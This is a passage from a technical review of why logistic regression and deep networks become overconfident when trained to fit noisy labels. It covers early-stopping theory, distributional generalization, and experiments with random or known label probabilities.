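Logistic regression can represent this rule exactly, so any failure comes from training, not from the choice of model. Two further conditions make the problem hard. The true logit $x^\top w^*$ has a standard deviation below some constant, so a fixed share of the labels is unpredictable however much data there is. The training set is still separable, because the inputs vary in at least $n$ directions.

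The simulation used 1,000 examples with 2,000 features. The $i$-th feature had variance $1/i^2$, and only the first 100 features affected the label, each with a true weight of 1. The true logit therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and about half the inputs have a label distribution closer to even than 70/30. Even a predictor that knew the true weights $w^*$ would get about 29% of new labels wrong. During training, the test NLL and test error both came close to their best possible values, then rose as the model began to interpolate the training data.

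To measure the damage, Wu and colleagues use the quantity

$$C(w)=\mathbb E\big[(\hat p(\text{cat}\mid x)-p(\text{cat}\mid x))^2\big]$$

$C$ is called the calibration error, but it is a squared per-input error. A model that predicts 85% on every input in the half-clear, half-ambiguous test set has an ECE of zero but a $C$ of 0.0225. $C$ is at most half the difference between the test NLL and the lowest achievable NLL. So as a model's test NLL approaches that minimum, its predictions must approach the label distribution.

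Their guarantee for early stopping rests on one inequality. For any comparison vector $u$, after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, with $\hat L$ for the training loss,

$$\frac{\|w_t-u\|^2}{2\eta t}+\hat L(w_t)\le\hat L(u)+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

As long as the model's training loss is above that of $u$, the loss terms can only lower the bound on the distance to $u$, so $\|w_t-u\|\le\|u\|$. The norm of $w_t$ is then at most twice that of $u$. Now let $u$ be the true weights, and suppose we stop at the first step where the model's training loss drops to theirs. The model then fits the training set as well as the true weights do, and its norm is still modest. Training loss and test loss are close for models with a modest norm, so the model's test loss must also be close to that of the true weights.

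Intuitively, training should stop once the model predicts the true probabilities, because the model can only lower the training loss further by fitting which labels happened to come up. If every label distribution were 70/30, the training loss at that point would be about 0.61, the entropy of the labels.

The full theorem allows $w^*$ to have infinitely many components, and even an infinite norm. Wu and colleagues keep the $k$ components that contribute most to the logit, call them $w^*_{0:k}$, and treat the rest as error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess test loss is at most a constant times

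$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\|w^*_{0:k}\|^2\}\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}}+\|w^*_{k:\infty}\|_\Sigma^2$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the features. The square root is the error from estimating $k$ components from $n$ examples, and the last term is the variance of the part of the true logit that lies in the other components. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero. So given enough data, gradient descent passes close to the true label distribution on every problem of this kind.

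The weakness of this result is that the stopping time depends on the training loss of the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues present it as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a usable algorithm. Developers usually stop when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this is the best point. It splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible adjustment of the probabilities. Across a variety of models, the two errors were lowest at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. In logistic regression, this corresponds to the norm and direction of the weights being best at different steps. The paper proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence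 afterwards.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for every problem in this class, if gradient descent never stops, with the norm growing forever and the direction settling, the test NLL goes to infinity and $C$ stays above a positive constant, $\exp(-c\|w^*\|_\Sigma)$ for some fixed $c$. This happens because the prediction for a 70/30 photograph ends up at 100% cat or 100% dog, with a squared error of 0.09 or 0.49. Even in the right direction, a large norm causes overconfidence. In their simulation, a model with exactly the right direction and an enormous norm would be nearly 100% confident everywhere but right only about 71% of the time.

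Lowering the norm afterwards would fix the confidence of that model, but interpolation can also damage the direction. Wu and colleagues prove this for problems in which only a few features matter and the number of directions in which the inputs vary is around $n\log n$. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant times

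$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln(n)\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

This only halves when the number of examples grows from a thousand to a trillion. Over the same range, if the feature variances fall like $1/i^2$, their bound on the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent shrinks by a factor of about a thousand. Temperature scaling can't close that gap because it doesn't change which class the model ranks highest.

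Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, extended the accuracy result to a different kind of label noise, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and a fixed fraction of the labels is flipped. They dropped the assumption that few features matter, and showed that early-stopped gradient descent reaches the best error rate any method could achieve, up to constants, when the feature variances decay quickly. With about $n\log n$ features, every linear interpolator has an excess error of at least order $1/\log n$. In their simulation, with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error fell and then rose again. Their stopping rule halts training when the norm of the weights reaches four times that of the ideal weights, so using it also requires knowing the ideal norm in advance. The theorem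 covers only accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the true label probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, while a logistic model's probabilities range from 0 to 1, so the model couldn't match the true probabilities exactly at any stopping time.

### A penalty on the weights does a similar job

L2 regularisation adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, which gives a finite solution even on separable data. The loss is $\log 2$ when all the weights are zero, so the penalty at the minimum can't exceed $\log 2$, and $\|w\|$ is at most $\sqrt{2\log 2/\lambda}$. For $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is about 11.8.

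Stopping after $t$ steps resembles training with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. Wu and colleagues show that the two resulting weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other and that their norms differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds hold at every step for any smooth convex loss, but they are loose, because tripling a logit difference raises a confidence of 70% to 93%. The match is tighter in linear regression, where *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a proof that the risk of stopping early is at most 1.69 times that of the matching L2 penalty.

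On separable data, shrinking the penalty towards zero and training forever both send the norm of the weights to infinity and their direction towards the maximum margin. The distance between the penalized and unpenalized weight vectors shrinks to zero if the examples closest to the boundary span the whole dataset. Otherwise it can grow forever, and Wu and colleagues give an example with only two data points. A very weak penalty therefore limits confidence about as little as a very long training run does.

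### Overconfidence without memorisation

A model can become overconfident even when it has too few parameters to fit every label. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) studies logistic regression with no penalty, fitted to far more examples $n$ than features $d$. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian and the labels from a logistic rule, so the model has the right form. The training set isn't separable, so the solution is finite. The model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

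To see why, fix a prediction $p$ and ask how often the label really is "cat" among inputs that receive it. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the fitted weights $\hat w$ and the true ones. (In this part $\hat w$ is the finite fitted solution.) For Gaussian inputs, the true frequency is

$$\mathbb E_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\cdot\sigma^{-1}(p)+\|w^*\|\sin\theta\cdot Z\right)\right]$$

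where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the model's logit difference. Estimation error enters in two ways.

The first part of the expression shrinks the logit. Suppose the fitted weights are the true weights plus an error $e$ at right angles to them. Each of the $d$ weights has an error variance of order $1/n$, so $\|e\|^2$ is of order $d/n$. The factor in front of $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is then $\|w^*\|^2/(\|w^*\|^2+\|e\|^2)$, which is below one. The error makes the fitted vector longer without helping it predict the labels. Logistic regression also overestimates the length of the weights along the true direction.

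The $Z$ term describes how much the true logits vary among inputs that the model can't tell apart. It averages to zero, but the logistic curve flattens out as it rises, so a true logit above the average raises the probability by less than one equally far below lowers it. For example, suppose both norms are 2 and the angle is 30 degrees. Among inputs that get a prediction of 90%, the average true logit corresponds to a probability of 87%, but the true frequency is only 83% because of the spread.

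Memorising noisy labels and training for long enough is sufficient to make logistic regression overconfident, but it isn't necessary, because a model that can't memorise its labels also becomes overconfident. The randomness of the labels matters in both cases. It shifts the weights a little when the model has few parameters, and a model with many parameters can also fit each sampled label. The effect differs considerably in size. Bai and colleagues' error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ as data accumulates, while the $C$ of Wu and colleagues' fully trained model stays above a fixed constant.

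The bias towards overconfidence depends on the number of features $d$ growing along with the number of training examples $n$. In the older theory, where $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. Bai and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to let $d$ grow in proportion to $n$. Their simulations with 100 features closely matched the predictions made under that assumption, for $d/n$ from 0.01 to 0.25.

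They also fitted logistic regression to real images, the first five classes of CIFAR-10 (25,000 training images, 3,072 features). They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities, so that the new labels followed a logistic model exactly. A model refitted to these labels was overconfident, and more so than the model fitted to the true labels. With five weights per feature, however, the model has about 15,000 weights for 25,000 images, so the data were not abundant.

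Underconfidence is possible, but it takes some effort to produce. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with other S-shaped curves, each with its matching loss, and found that the model is overconfident where the curve bends downwards at the predicted logit. The logistic function bends downwards everywhere above 50%. If a curve bends upwards strongly enough, averaging over $Z$ raises the true frequency instead of lowering it, and the model can become underconfident. They built such a curve, $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{4\pi}(z-\sin z)$ in its central part, and got underconfidence for predictions between 50% and 51%. No curve can produce underconfidence at every confidence level, because all of them have to flatten out as they approach 100%.

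More ordinarily, underconfidence comes from too much regularisation, which makes the weight norm too small. Bai and colleagues note that an L2 penalty generally reduces calibration error as long as it shrinks the weights without turning them too far from the direction of the true weights, and that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) extends the exact calculation to L2-regularised logistic regression, where both over- and underconfidence occur.

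The angle $\theta$ also determines how much to correct the model's predictions. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, estimate $\theta$ from the data and move each prediction towards an uninformative guess, further when the angle is larger. They prove that the adjusted predictions are calibrated and closer to the label distribution than those from any other adjustment of the model's logits. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, converges to the same predictions with enough held-out data if the labels follow a Gaussian S-curve, which is very close to the logistic one. When that curve is symmetric, the added number is zero and Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling. The proofs assume Gaussian features. Even the best adjustment does not remove the grouping loss, because it gives the same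 prediction to all inputs with the same logit.

### What carries over to deep networks

Of the results for logistic regression, the growth of the norm carries over best to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers a deep network only if a single layer is training and the activation pattern has stopped changing. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes these restrictions for a broad class of networks, including ones with residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). It uses the exponential loss, which is nearly identical to NLL on well-fitted examples with two classes. Once the training loss is small enough, the norm of all the weights goes to infinity and their direction converges. If multiplying every weight by $a$ multiplies the output by roughly $a^M$, the norm grows like $(\log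 t)^{1/M}$, so the output grows like $\log t$, the same rate as in logistic regression.

These theorems describe the training path and the training examples. If the network's output scales with its weights in the same way at a new input, its confidence there will also approach 100%, but the theorems don't show how close it gets in a run of realistic length. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, settled on a different direction from gradient descent. But with any method, the training loss can go to zero only if the logit differences go to infinity.

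There is less theory on the value of early stopping in networks. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer, training only that layer's incoming weights. It proves that, for any label distribution on bounded inputs, the early-stopped network's probabilities converge to the true ones as the data, the width and the training time grow. The paper doesn't prove that stopping is necessary, except in a toy case with a single input feature. There, any rule that fits every training label, and predicts the same label between neighbouring points that share it, must do badly on noisy data. If 30% of labels are "dog" at random, about 9% of neighbouring pairs are both "dog", and the rule predicts "dog" everywhere between them. More data brings neighbouring points closer together but doesn't reduce the share of pairs that are both "dog".

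Fitting random labels may do less harm when inputs are high-dimensional. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars from CIFAR-10, with each car labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, and measured the error on new cats and dogs. Small and shallow models got worse as they fitted the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, so early stopping did not help them. The result also held with cross-entropy loss, with data augmentation, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

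A kernel model, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, shows the same behaviour when trained with squared error. It learns the shared rule through one component of the similarity measure. The other component lets it fit individual labels while barely affecting its predictions elsewhere, so at new inputs the fully trained model acts like a linear model with an L2 penalty. Whether early stopping helps depends on the balance between the components and on the share of random labels. For one kernel, it helped only when more than 26% of labels were random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point.

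This is evidence against extending Wu and colleagues' accuracy result to deep networks. It isn't evidence about their confidence result, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured only which class the model ranked highest, and a growing norm doesn't change that. Training also doesn't push Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model towards certainty, since squared error is lowest at finite outputs. With NLL, a model with fixed features is a logistic regression on those features, and if it can fit every training label, its logit differences grow without limit, even at new inputs.

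## Experiments with random or known label probabilities

The theorems about how confident deep networks become apply only to the training examples, so experiments are needed to find out whether a deep network that has memorised its labels is also overconfident on new images. Ordinary datasets are poorly suited to this because nobody knows the true label probabilities for each image. Several groups have therefore chosen the probabilities themselves, drawn one label per image, and trained networks on those labels.

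### Mislabelled cats

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, replaced the ten classes of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with two, "animal" and "object". They labeled each cat "object" with probability 30% and "animal" otherwise, and gave every other image its correct label. They trained a WideResNet (a wide convolutional network with residual connections) until it fitted every training label, then looked at which class it ranked highest for each test image.

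The network output "object" for roughly 30% of the test cats, even though only 3% of all the labels were wrong. Its outputs for the other animals were largely unaffected. Ignoring the wrong labels and outputting "animal" for every cat would have given the highest accuracy on new labels. The errors could also have spread thinly over all the animals, since no label distinguished cats from dogs.

Nakkiran and Bansal describe this as sampling. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label every time, but the trained network behaves like one draw from the label distribution at each new input:

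$$f(x)\sim p(y\mid x)$$

The pattern held at other label probabilities. In one experiment, images from one CIFAR-10 class were relabelled as another class with a probability that varied from 0 to 1. The best classifier would never make this confusion when the probability was below 50% and always make it above 50%, but the network's rate of confusion on test images rose roughly in line with the probability. In another experiment, each image kept its class label with probability 50% and was relabelled as one of two other classes with probabilities 20% and 30%. The network reproduced this pattern of confusions on the test set.

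These experiments used only the network's top class, not its probabilities, but the top class is enough to give a minimum error for each input. With two classes, the network gives its top class a probability of at least 50%. The true probability of "object" for each test cat is 30%, so on the 30% of test cats for which the network outputs "object", its probability for "object" is at least 20 percentage points too high. If it is nearly certain, the error is about 70 points. Its accuracy on newly drawn labels for the test cats is about 58%, the same as for photographs whose labels it has memorised.

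Decision trees and kernel machines don't train with NLL, but they also reproduce the label noise on test data when they fit every training label. A model that interpolates noisy data seems to predict as if it were sampling from the label distribution, whatever its loss. The loss then influences how confident the model is in each sampled answer.

Early in training, the WideResNet had not yet fitted the wrong labels and did not reproduce them on the test set. As training went on, the confusions on the training and test sets grew together. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label. The two findings are compatible where the random labels were on cars and the test was on cats and dogs, because Nakkiran and Bansal also found that the errors stay within the relabelled class. They are hard to reconcile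 where the random labels were on the cats and dogs themselves, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová got the same result there. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained on far fewer images (7,000 in the main experiment), and the studies differ in other ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Which images share a draw

A fully connected network did not reproduce the noise nearly as well. It misclassifies 37% of CIFAR-10 test images even when trained on the correct labels. Since it can't reliably tell cats from dogs, it can't confine the errors to cats.

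Nakkiran and Bansal turn this observation into a definition. Let $L$ be any way of sorting inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They call $L$ distinguishable, with error $\varepsilon$, if the same training procedure on the same number of examples would predict the group of a new input with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when it trains on the groups as labels. Their conjecture is that for every distinguishable $L$, an interpolating classifier $f$ satisfies

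$$(L(x),f(x))\;\approx_\varepsilon\;(L(x),y)$$

where $\approx_\varepsilon$ means that the two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. In words, the classifier outputs each label about as often within a group as that label occurs there. The groups don't have to appear anywhere in the training labels.

The conjecture also applies to ordinary labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, gets only 56.5% of test images right on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including 116 kinds of dog. But it separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet predicts a terrier breed for nearly the same share of dogs, 20.9%, though often for the wrong ones.

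For an ambiguous photograph, this means that the network draws from the label distribution of the finest group it can recognise, which may be broader than the photograph's own. In the test set that is half clear cats and half 70/30 photographs, the conjecture predicts that a network that interpolates but can't separate the two halves will output "dog" for about 15% of each. A network that can separate them should output "dog" for about 30% of the ambiguous half and none of the clear half, so better features confine the problem to the ambiguous examples but don't remove it.

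Nakkiran and Bansal also ran a preliminary test of whether the draw matches the distribution for individual images. They relabelled handwritten zeros as ones with probability 40% and trained 100 kernel classifiers, each on 5,000 random images with newly drawn noise. For each test image, they compared the share of classifiers that output each digit with the label distribution. The average total variation distance was 0.036. The 100 classifiers together came close to the 60/40 split, although each one outputs only one digit per image.

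### The nearest-neighbour proof

There is no proof of the conjecture for neural networks, but Nakkiran and Bansal proved it for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the observed label of the closest training example. This rule interpolates the training data because each training input is its own nearest neighbour.

Let $x$ be a new input, $\hat x$ its closest training example and $\hat y$ the observed label of $\hat x$. The proof has two steps:

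$$(\hat y,L(x))\;\approx_\varepsilon\;(\hat y,L(\hat x))\;\approx_\delta\;(y,L(x))$$

The first step holds because $L$ is distinguishable. For the nearest-neighbour rule, this means exactly that $x$ and $\hat x$ belong to the same group except with probability $\varepsilon$, so swapping one group for the other changes little. The second step assumes that the training example closest to a random new input is itself distributed like a random input, up to an error $\delta$. This assumption would fail if some kind of image were the closest neighbour far more often than it occurs in the data. Under the assumption, $\hat y$ is the observed label of a random example, which is one draw from that example's label distribution.

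The guarantee is looser for small groups. Cats are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the relabelled cats are 3% of all images. If $\varepsilon+\delta$ is 1%, the theorem implies that cats for which the rule outputs "object" make up 2% to 4% of all test images, or 20% to 40% of the cats.

The proof doesn't extend to rules that take a vote among several neighbours. A rule that uses one neighbour copies that neighbour's random label, but voting pools the labels of similar images, which moves it towards always choosing the more likely label. For example, if each of eleven neighbouring cats has a 30% chance of being labelled "object", then "object" wins the vote only about 8% of the time.

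### Networks that agree as often as they are right

If every network acts like one draw, there should be a relationship between how often two networks agree and how often each is right. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that for two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$, trained in the same way on separate datasets,

$$P[f_1(x)=y]\approx P[f_1(x)=f_2(x)]$$

For example, suppose a photograph has two possible labels, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The output of $f_1$ is one draw from this distribution, so it matches a newly drawn label 58% of the time. The output of $f_2$ is another draw from the same distribution, so $f_1$ matches it 58% of the time too.

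They tested this with pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with kernel machines, and with decision trees on 92 tabular datasets. Agreement and test accuracy were close in nearly all of them, even for classifiers with high error. They added no label noise in these experiments, so the randomness came mostly from which examples each classifier trained on. A developer can therefore use agreement to estimate accuracy on new inputs without labelling them.

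Agreement and accuracy match only on average. For a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 images, average agreement was within 0.8 percentage points of average accuracy, but on a typical single image the two differed by about 13 points. If every classifier misreads an image in the same way, that image has full agreement and zero accuracy, and images where accuracy exceeds agreement offset it in the average. The same kind of cancellation allows a calibrated model to have large per-input errors. The claim that a network behaves like one draw from the label distribution therefore holds better over groups of images than for each one.

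### Confidence around the training images

The experiments above do not show how confident the sampled answers are. In *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) measured probabilities instead of decisions, starting close to the training images. They trained five architectures for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) on 5,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. They also used a copy of CIFAR-10 with completely random labels.

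For each training image, they found the distance to the closest training image with a different label. They then drew 500 random points on a sphere around the image and averaged the probability that the network gave to the original image's label at those points. They repeated this for radii from zero to half the distance to the other image.

The average confidence stayed close to 100% until the radius reached about 0.2 to 0.3 of the distance, for every architecture and dataset, and it varied little from image to image. Random labels made no difference. When labels are random, the true probability of each class is 10% at every image, so the networks were about 90 percentage points overconfident throughout these neighbourhoods.

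The pattern seems to depend on interpolation. On CIFAR-10, three of the five architectures showed it after 50 epochs, and the results after 250 epochs looked nearly the same as after 500. The architectures with flat, near-certain curves were the ones that had reached zero training error. The pattern also largely persisted when Chidambaram and Ge trained on the full datasets and used a fixed radius.

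It is less clear how far this result applies to new photographs. A random point on a small sphere around an image is the same image with random noise added. The images have 3,072 pixel values, scaled to have a variance of one, and the smallest distance between two differently labelled images was about 10. A random step of a quarter of that distance changes each value by about 0.045 standard deviations, which would be hard to see. So the experiment shows that certainty about a memorised label extends to near-copies of the training image, but a photograph of a different cat is much further away.

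Chidambaram and Ge also repeated the measurement around 1,000 held-out images from each dataset. The average probability of the image's label was no longer close to 100% and varied more, although it was still above 90% for several combinations of architecture and dataset. They attributed this to the networks' imperfect test accuracy. This measurement can't show whether the networks were overconfident on the test images, because it depends on both confidence and accuracy. A network that was 99% confident everywhere and right 70% of the time would score about 70%, as would one that was always right with 70% confidence.

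They also prove a theorem for neighbourhoods that are large enough. In the simplest case, the input is a single number and there are $k$ classes. Each class is spread evenly over an interval, and the intervals overlap in pairs. Where two classes overlap, each label has a probability of 50%. Suppose the network gives almost all the probability to one label in a small interval around each training example, and these intervals together cover a fixed share of the overlap. On that share, the other label gets almost no probability, though it comes up half the time. The expected KL divergence from the label distribution is then at least of order $\log k$, so up to a constant factor it is no better than guessing uniformly among the classes. This holds even at the best possible temperature, because a temperature high enough to raise the neglected label's probability also raises the probabilities of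 classes that are impossible at that input.

The theorem extends to any number of dimensions, provided that the neighbourhoods still cover a fixed share of the region where classes overlap. This condition is much stronger in high dimensions. Shrinking a ball's radius to a quarter leaves a quarter of its length in one dimension, 6% of its area in two, and about $10^{-18}$ of its volume in thirty. So a measured radius of 0.2 to 0.3 of the distance between images doesn't show that photographs meet the condition.

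### Twenty networks and the same random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, directly examined predictions on unseen images. They replaced every label in the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set with one of the ten classes at random, then trained 20 convolutional networks on it. The networks shared the same random labels and differed only in their initial weights. Training continued for up to 100 epochs, or until the networks had fitted the labels almost perfectly. After each epoch, Attri and Guth recorded the predicted probabilities for every training and test image.

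They summarised uncertainty by the entropy of each network's prediction, and disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $p_m$ for the prediction of network $m$, $\bar p$ for the average over the $M=20$ networks, and $H$ for entropy, this is

$$\text{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)$$

If all the networks assign probability 1 to the same class, both terms are zero. If half assign probability 1 to one class and half to another, the second term is still zero, but the average prediction is 50/50 and the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

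On the training images, the networks disagreed for a while as they memorised the random labels, then converged on them almost perfectly. On the test images, each network became more confident while the disagreement between networks rose. Their accuracy against the real CIFAR-10 labels stayed near chance because the training labels were random. In further runs with different initial weights, the predicted labels for a test image were spread uniformly over the ten classes.

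This experiment is the clearest case of certainty carrying over to new inputs. Every class had a probability of 10% for every image, so the correct output was 10% for each class. The networks instead moved towards certainty about a class that depended on their initial weights. A network that is 99% confident on these images is overconfident by 89 percentage points.

The result also suggests that the randomness in the one draw doesn't come only from the training labels, as it does in the nearest-neighbour rule. All 20 networks had memorised the same labels, so if they looked up the closest training image by the same fixed measure of similarity, they would all give the same answer. They didn't, so either each network learns its own measure of similarity or the comparison with nearest neighbours fails away from the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal had similarly noticed that, for neural networks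 and decision trees, retraining on the same data with new random choices sometimes spread the predictions out much as new training data would.

For comparison, Attri and Guth trained 20 networks with the real labels. These networks disagreed little on the test images, although their uncertainty and test NLL diverged somewhat. Attri and Guth trained another 20 networks on images made of random pixels. On new random images, the disagreement among these networks closely followed what would be expected if each network's top class were independent of the others'. The networks trained on natural images with random labels disagreed a little less than that, so their predictions still shared some structure.

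Completely random labels are an extreme case because there is no rule to learn. There is a rule for a photograph with 70/30 label probabilities, and a network could in principle learn it and memorise the exceptions without the exceptions affecting its predictions for other photographs.

### Faces with known risks

In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021) studied the case in between, where labels are partly predictable, by a known amount. (This is not the Liu who wrote *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*.) They used the age-labelled faces in UTKFace and invented a disease whose risk depends only on age. In the simplest version, a person aged $z$ has the disease with probability $z/100$. For each face, they drew once whether the person has the disease, then trained the network on the photograph and that single yes-or-no label. To predict the risk for a new face,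 the network has to learn to judge age and convert it into risk, without ages or risks as training targets.

Early in training, the loss fell on both the training and validation faces, and the predicted probabilities were reasonably calibrated. Later, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss rose, and the predicted probabilities collapsed towards 0% or 100%. This happened on test faces as well as on the training photographs the network had memorised.

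For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same faces but drew a new label for every face in every epoch. Over a long run, each face has many labels, so memorising any one of them doesn't lower the loss. This is the most direct test of the explanation in this section because only the number of labels per face changes. The networks with new labels didn't collapse, and their probabilities were well calibrated.

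The table gives the mean squared difference between predicted and true risk on test faces for five ways of turning age into risk. For the network trained with one fixed label per face, the table uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so it comes from before the collapse.

| Risk at age $z$ | New labels every epoch | One fixed label, stopped early | One certain draw per face (calculated) |
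|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $z/100$ | 0.0114 | 0.0421 | 0.177 |
| Sigmoid, a steep rise around age 29 | 0.0534 | 0.0616 | 0.107 |
| Centred, $z/300+0.35$ | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.241 |
| Skewed, $z/250$ | 0.0022 | 0.0040 | 0.108 |
| Discrete, five steps from 10% to 90% | 0.0152 | 0.0224 | 0.193 |

The last column is an estimate of how bad a fully collapsed network would be if it behaved like one draw from the label distribution and was certain of it. For a face with true risk $p$, such a network outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected squared error is

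$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

The average of $p(1-p)$ over the test faces follows from the Brier scores that Liu and colleagues report. Their version of the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk $\hat p$ and the label $y$ (1 for disease and 0 for none), and on new faces it satisfies

$$\mathbb E[(\hat p-y)^2]=\mathbb E[(\hat p-p)^2]+\mathbb E[p(1-p)]$$

In the linear case, the network stopped early has a Brier score of 0.218 and a squared error of 0.042, a difference of 0.176. The difference for the network with new labels is 0.178. A network that predicted one randomly drawn label per face with certainty would therefore have about four times the squared error of the network stopped early, and about fifteen times that of the network with new labels. A collapsed network might have a slightly lower error, since it might be certain of the likelier outcome more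 often than a random draw would be.

Training with one fixed label per face increases the error even before the collapse. In the linear case, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 21 percentage points with one fixed label and 11 with new labels, so new labels remove nearly three quarters of the squared error. They remove only 13% in the sigmoid case, where the risk rises from about 10% at age 20 to 94% at age 40. Most people's outcomes are then nearly certain, and small mistakes about age lead to large mistakes about risk. More labels for the same faces do little to help the network judge the age of a new face. Most of the sigmoid error is therefore epistemic, and reducing it would require more faces.

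Early stopping works much better than training to the end, but not as well as having more labels. This may be because the network started to fit individual labels before the validation loss reached its lowest point, or because single labels contain too little information about how risk depends on age. The table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

These experiments also show how misleading ECE can be. Here ECE compares the predicted risk with the observed rate of disease, instead of using only the top class. In the sigmoid case, the network with new labels has a slightly worse ECE than the one stopped early (6.4 points against 6.2, well within the margin of error), even though its risks are closer to the true ones. Liu and colleagues found that the Brier score tracks the squared error against the true risks, but ECE and a common measure of how well a model ranks cases do not.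 The Brier score tracks it because, by the equation above, the two differ on a given test set only by a term that doesn't depend on the model.

Liu and colleagues chose the five risk curves to resemble real problems, including predicting rain from radar images, collisions from dashcam video and five-year survival from slides of lung tumours. Each input in these real problems has only one observed outcome, as in the face experiment. Networks stopped early had ECEs of about 11, 4 and 12 points respectively. The true probabilities are unknown, so the errors could also have other causes.

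### Two overlapping clouds

By contrast, Mucsányi and colleagues trained a small network on two overlapping Gaussian clouds with one label per point, and it predicted nearly correct probabilities. The image experiments differ from this one in several ways that affect how easily a network can fit each label separately.

The most obvious difference is the number of dimensions, which determines how close together the training examples are. In a unit square, the typical distance from one of 10,000 random points to its closest neighbour is about 0.005. To give two such neighbours opposite labels with 99% confidence, the network's logit difference has to change by 9.2 over that distance. In Chidambaram and Ge's image datasets, even the closest pair with different labels was about 10 apart, roughly an eighth of the typical distance of 78 between two random images. A network trained on images can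 therefore fit contradictory labels without its output changing abruptly.

Collecting more data shrinks the gaps between points quickly in two dimensions but hardly at all in high dimensions. If inputs vary in $d$ directions, the distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points. Doubling $n$ brings neighbours 29% closer in two dimensions and about 2% closer in thirty.

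Capacity matters because a network that is too small for its dataset has to pool labels. Attri and Guth trained networks of eight widths on datasets of 3,125 to 50,000 randomly labelled images. The width needed to memorise the labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so ten times as many images needed a network about 2.5 times as wide. A small network trained on many points in the plane, like the one in the textbook, is too small to memorise its labels, while most modern image classifiers are large enough to do so.

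A network with enough capacity to fit random labels does so only if it is trained for long enough. Attri and Guth also measured how many epochs their networks took to fit 95% of the training labels. They fitted a curve to the results, and for very large datasets it levels off at about 10 epochs for real labels and 35 for random ones. Networks learn the predictable part of the labels sooner than the unpredictable part, so Liu and colleagues' networks predict risks well for a period during training. Stopping within that period has a similar effect to using a smaller network.

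A simulation by Liu and colleagues holds the first two of these factors fixed. They fitted logistic regression to 500 examples with 500 features, only one of which affected the label. With one fixed label per example, the predicted probabilities improved at first and then collapsed to 0 and 1. When they drew new labels at every step, the same model on the same inputs converged to the true probabilities. High dimension and high capacity harmed the predictions only when each example had a single label to memorise.

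Low dimension alone doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Nakkiran and Bansal's theorem has no condition on the number of dimensions, so even on two Gaussian clouds with millions of training points, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule would output one random draw from the label probabilities at each new point. Adding more points would not make it choose the likelier label every time. A dense dataset prevents overconfidence in a neural network only if the network is too small, or trains too briefly, to fit the individual labels.

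## Loss and confidence during training on standard image benchmarks

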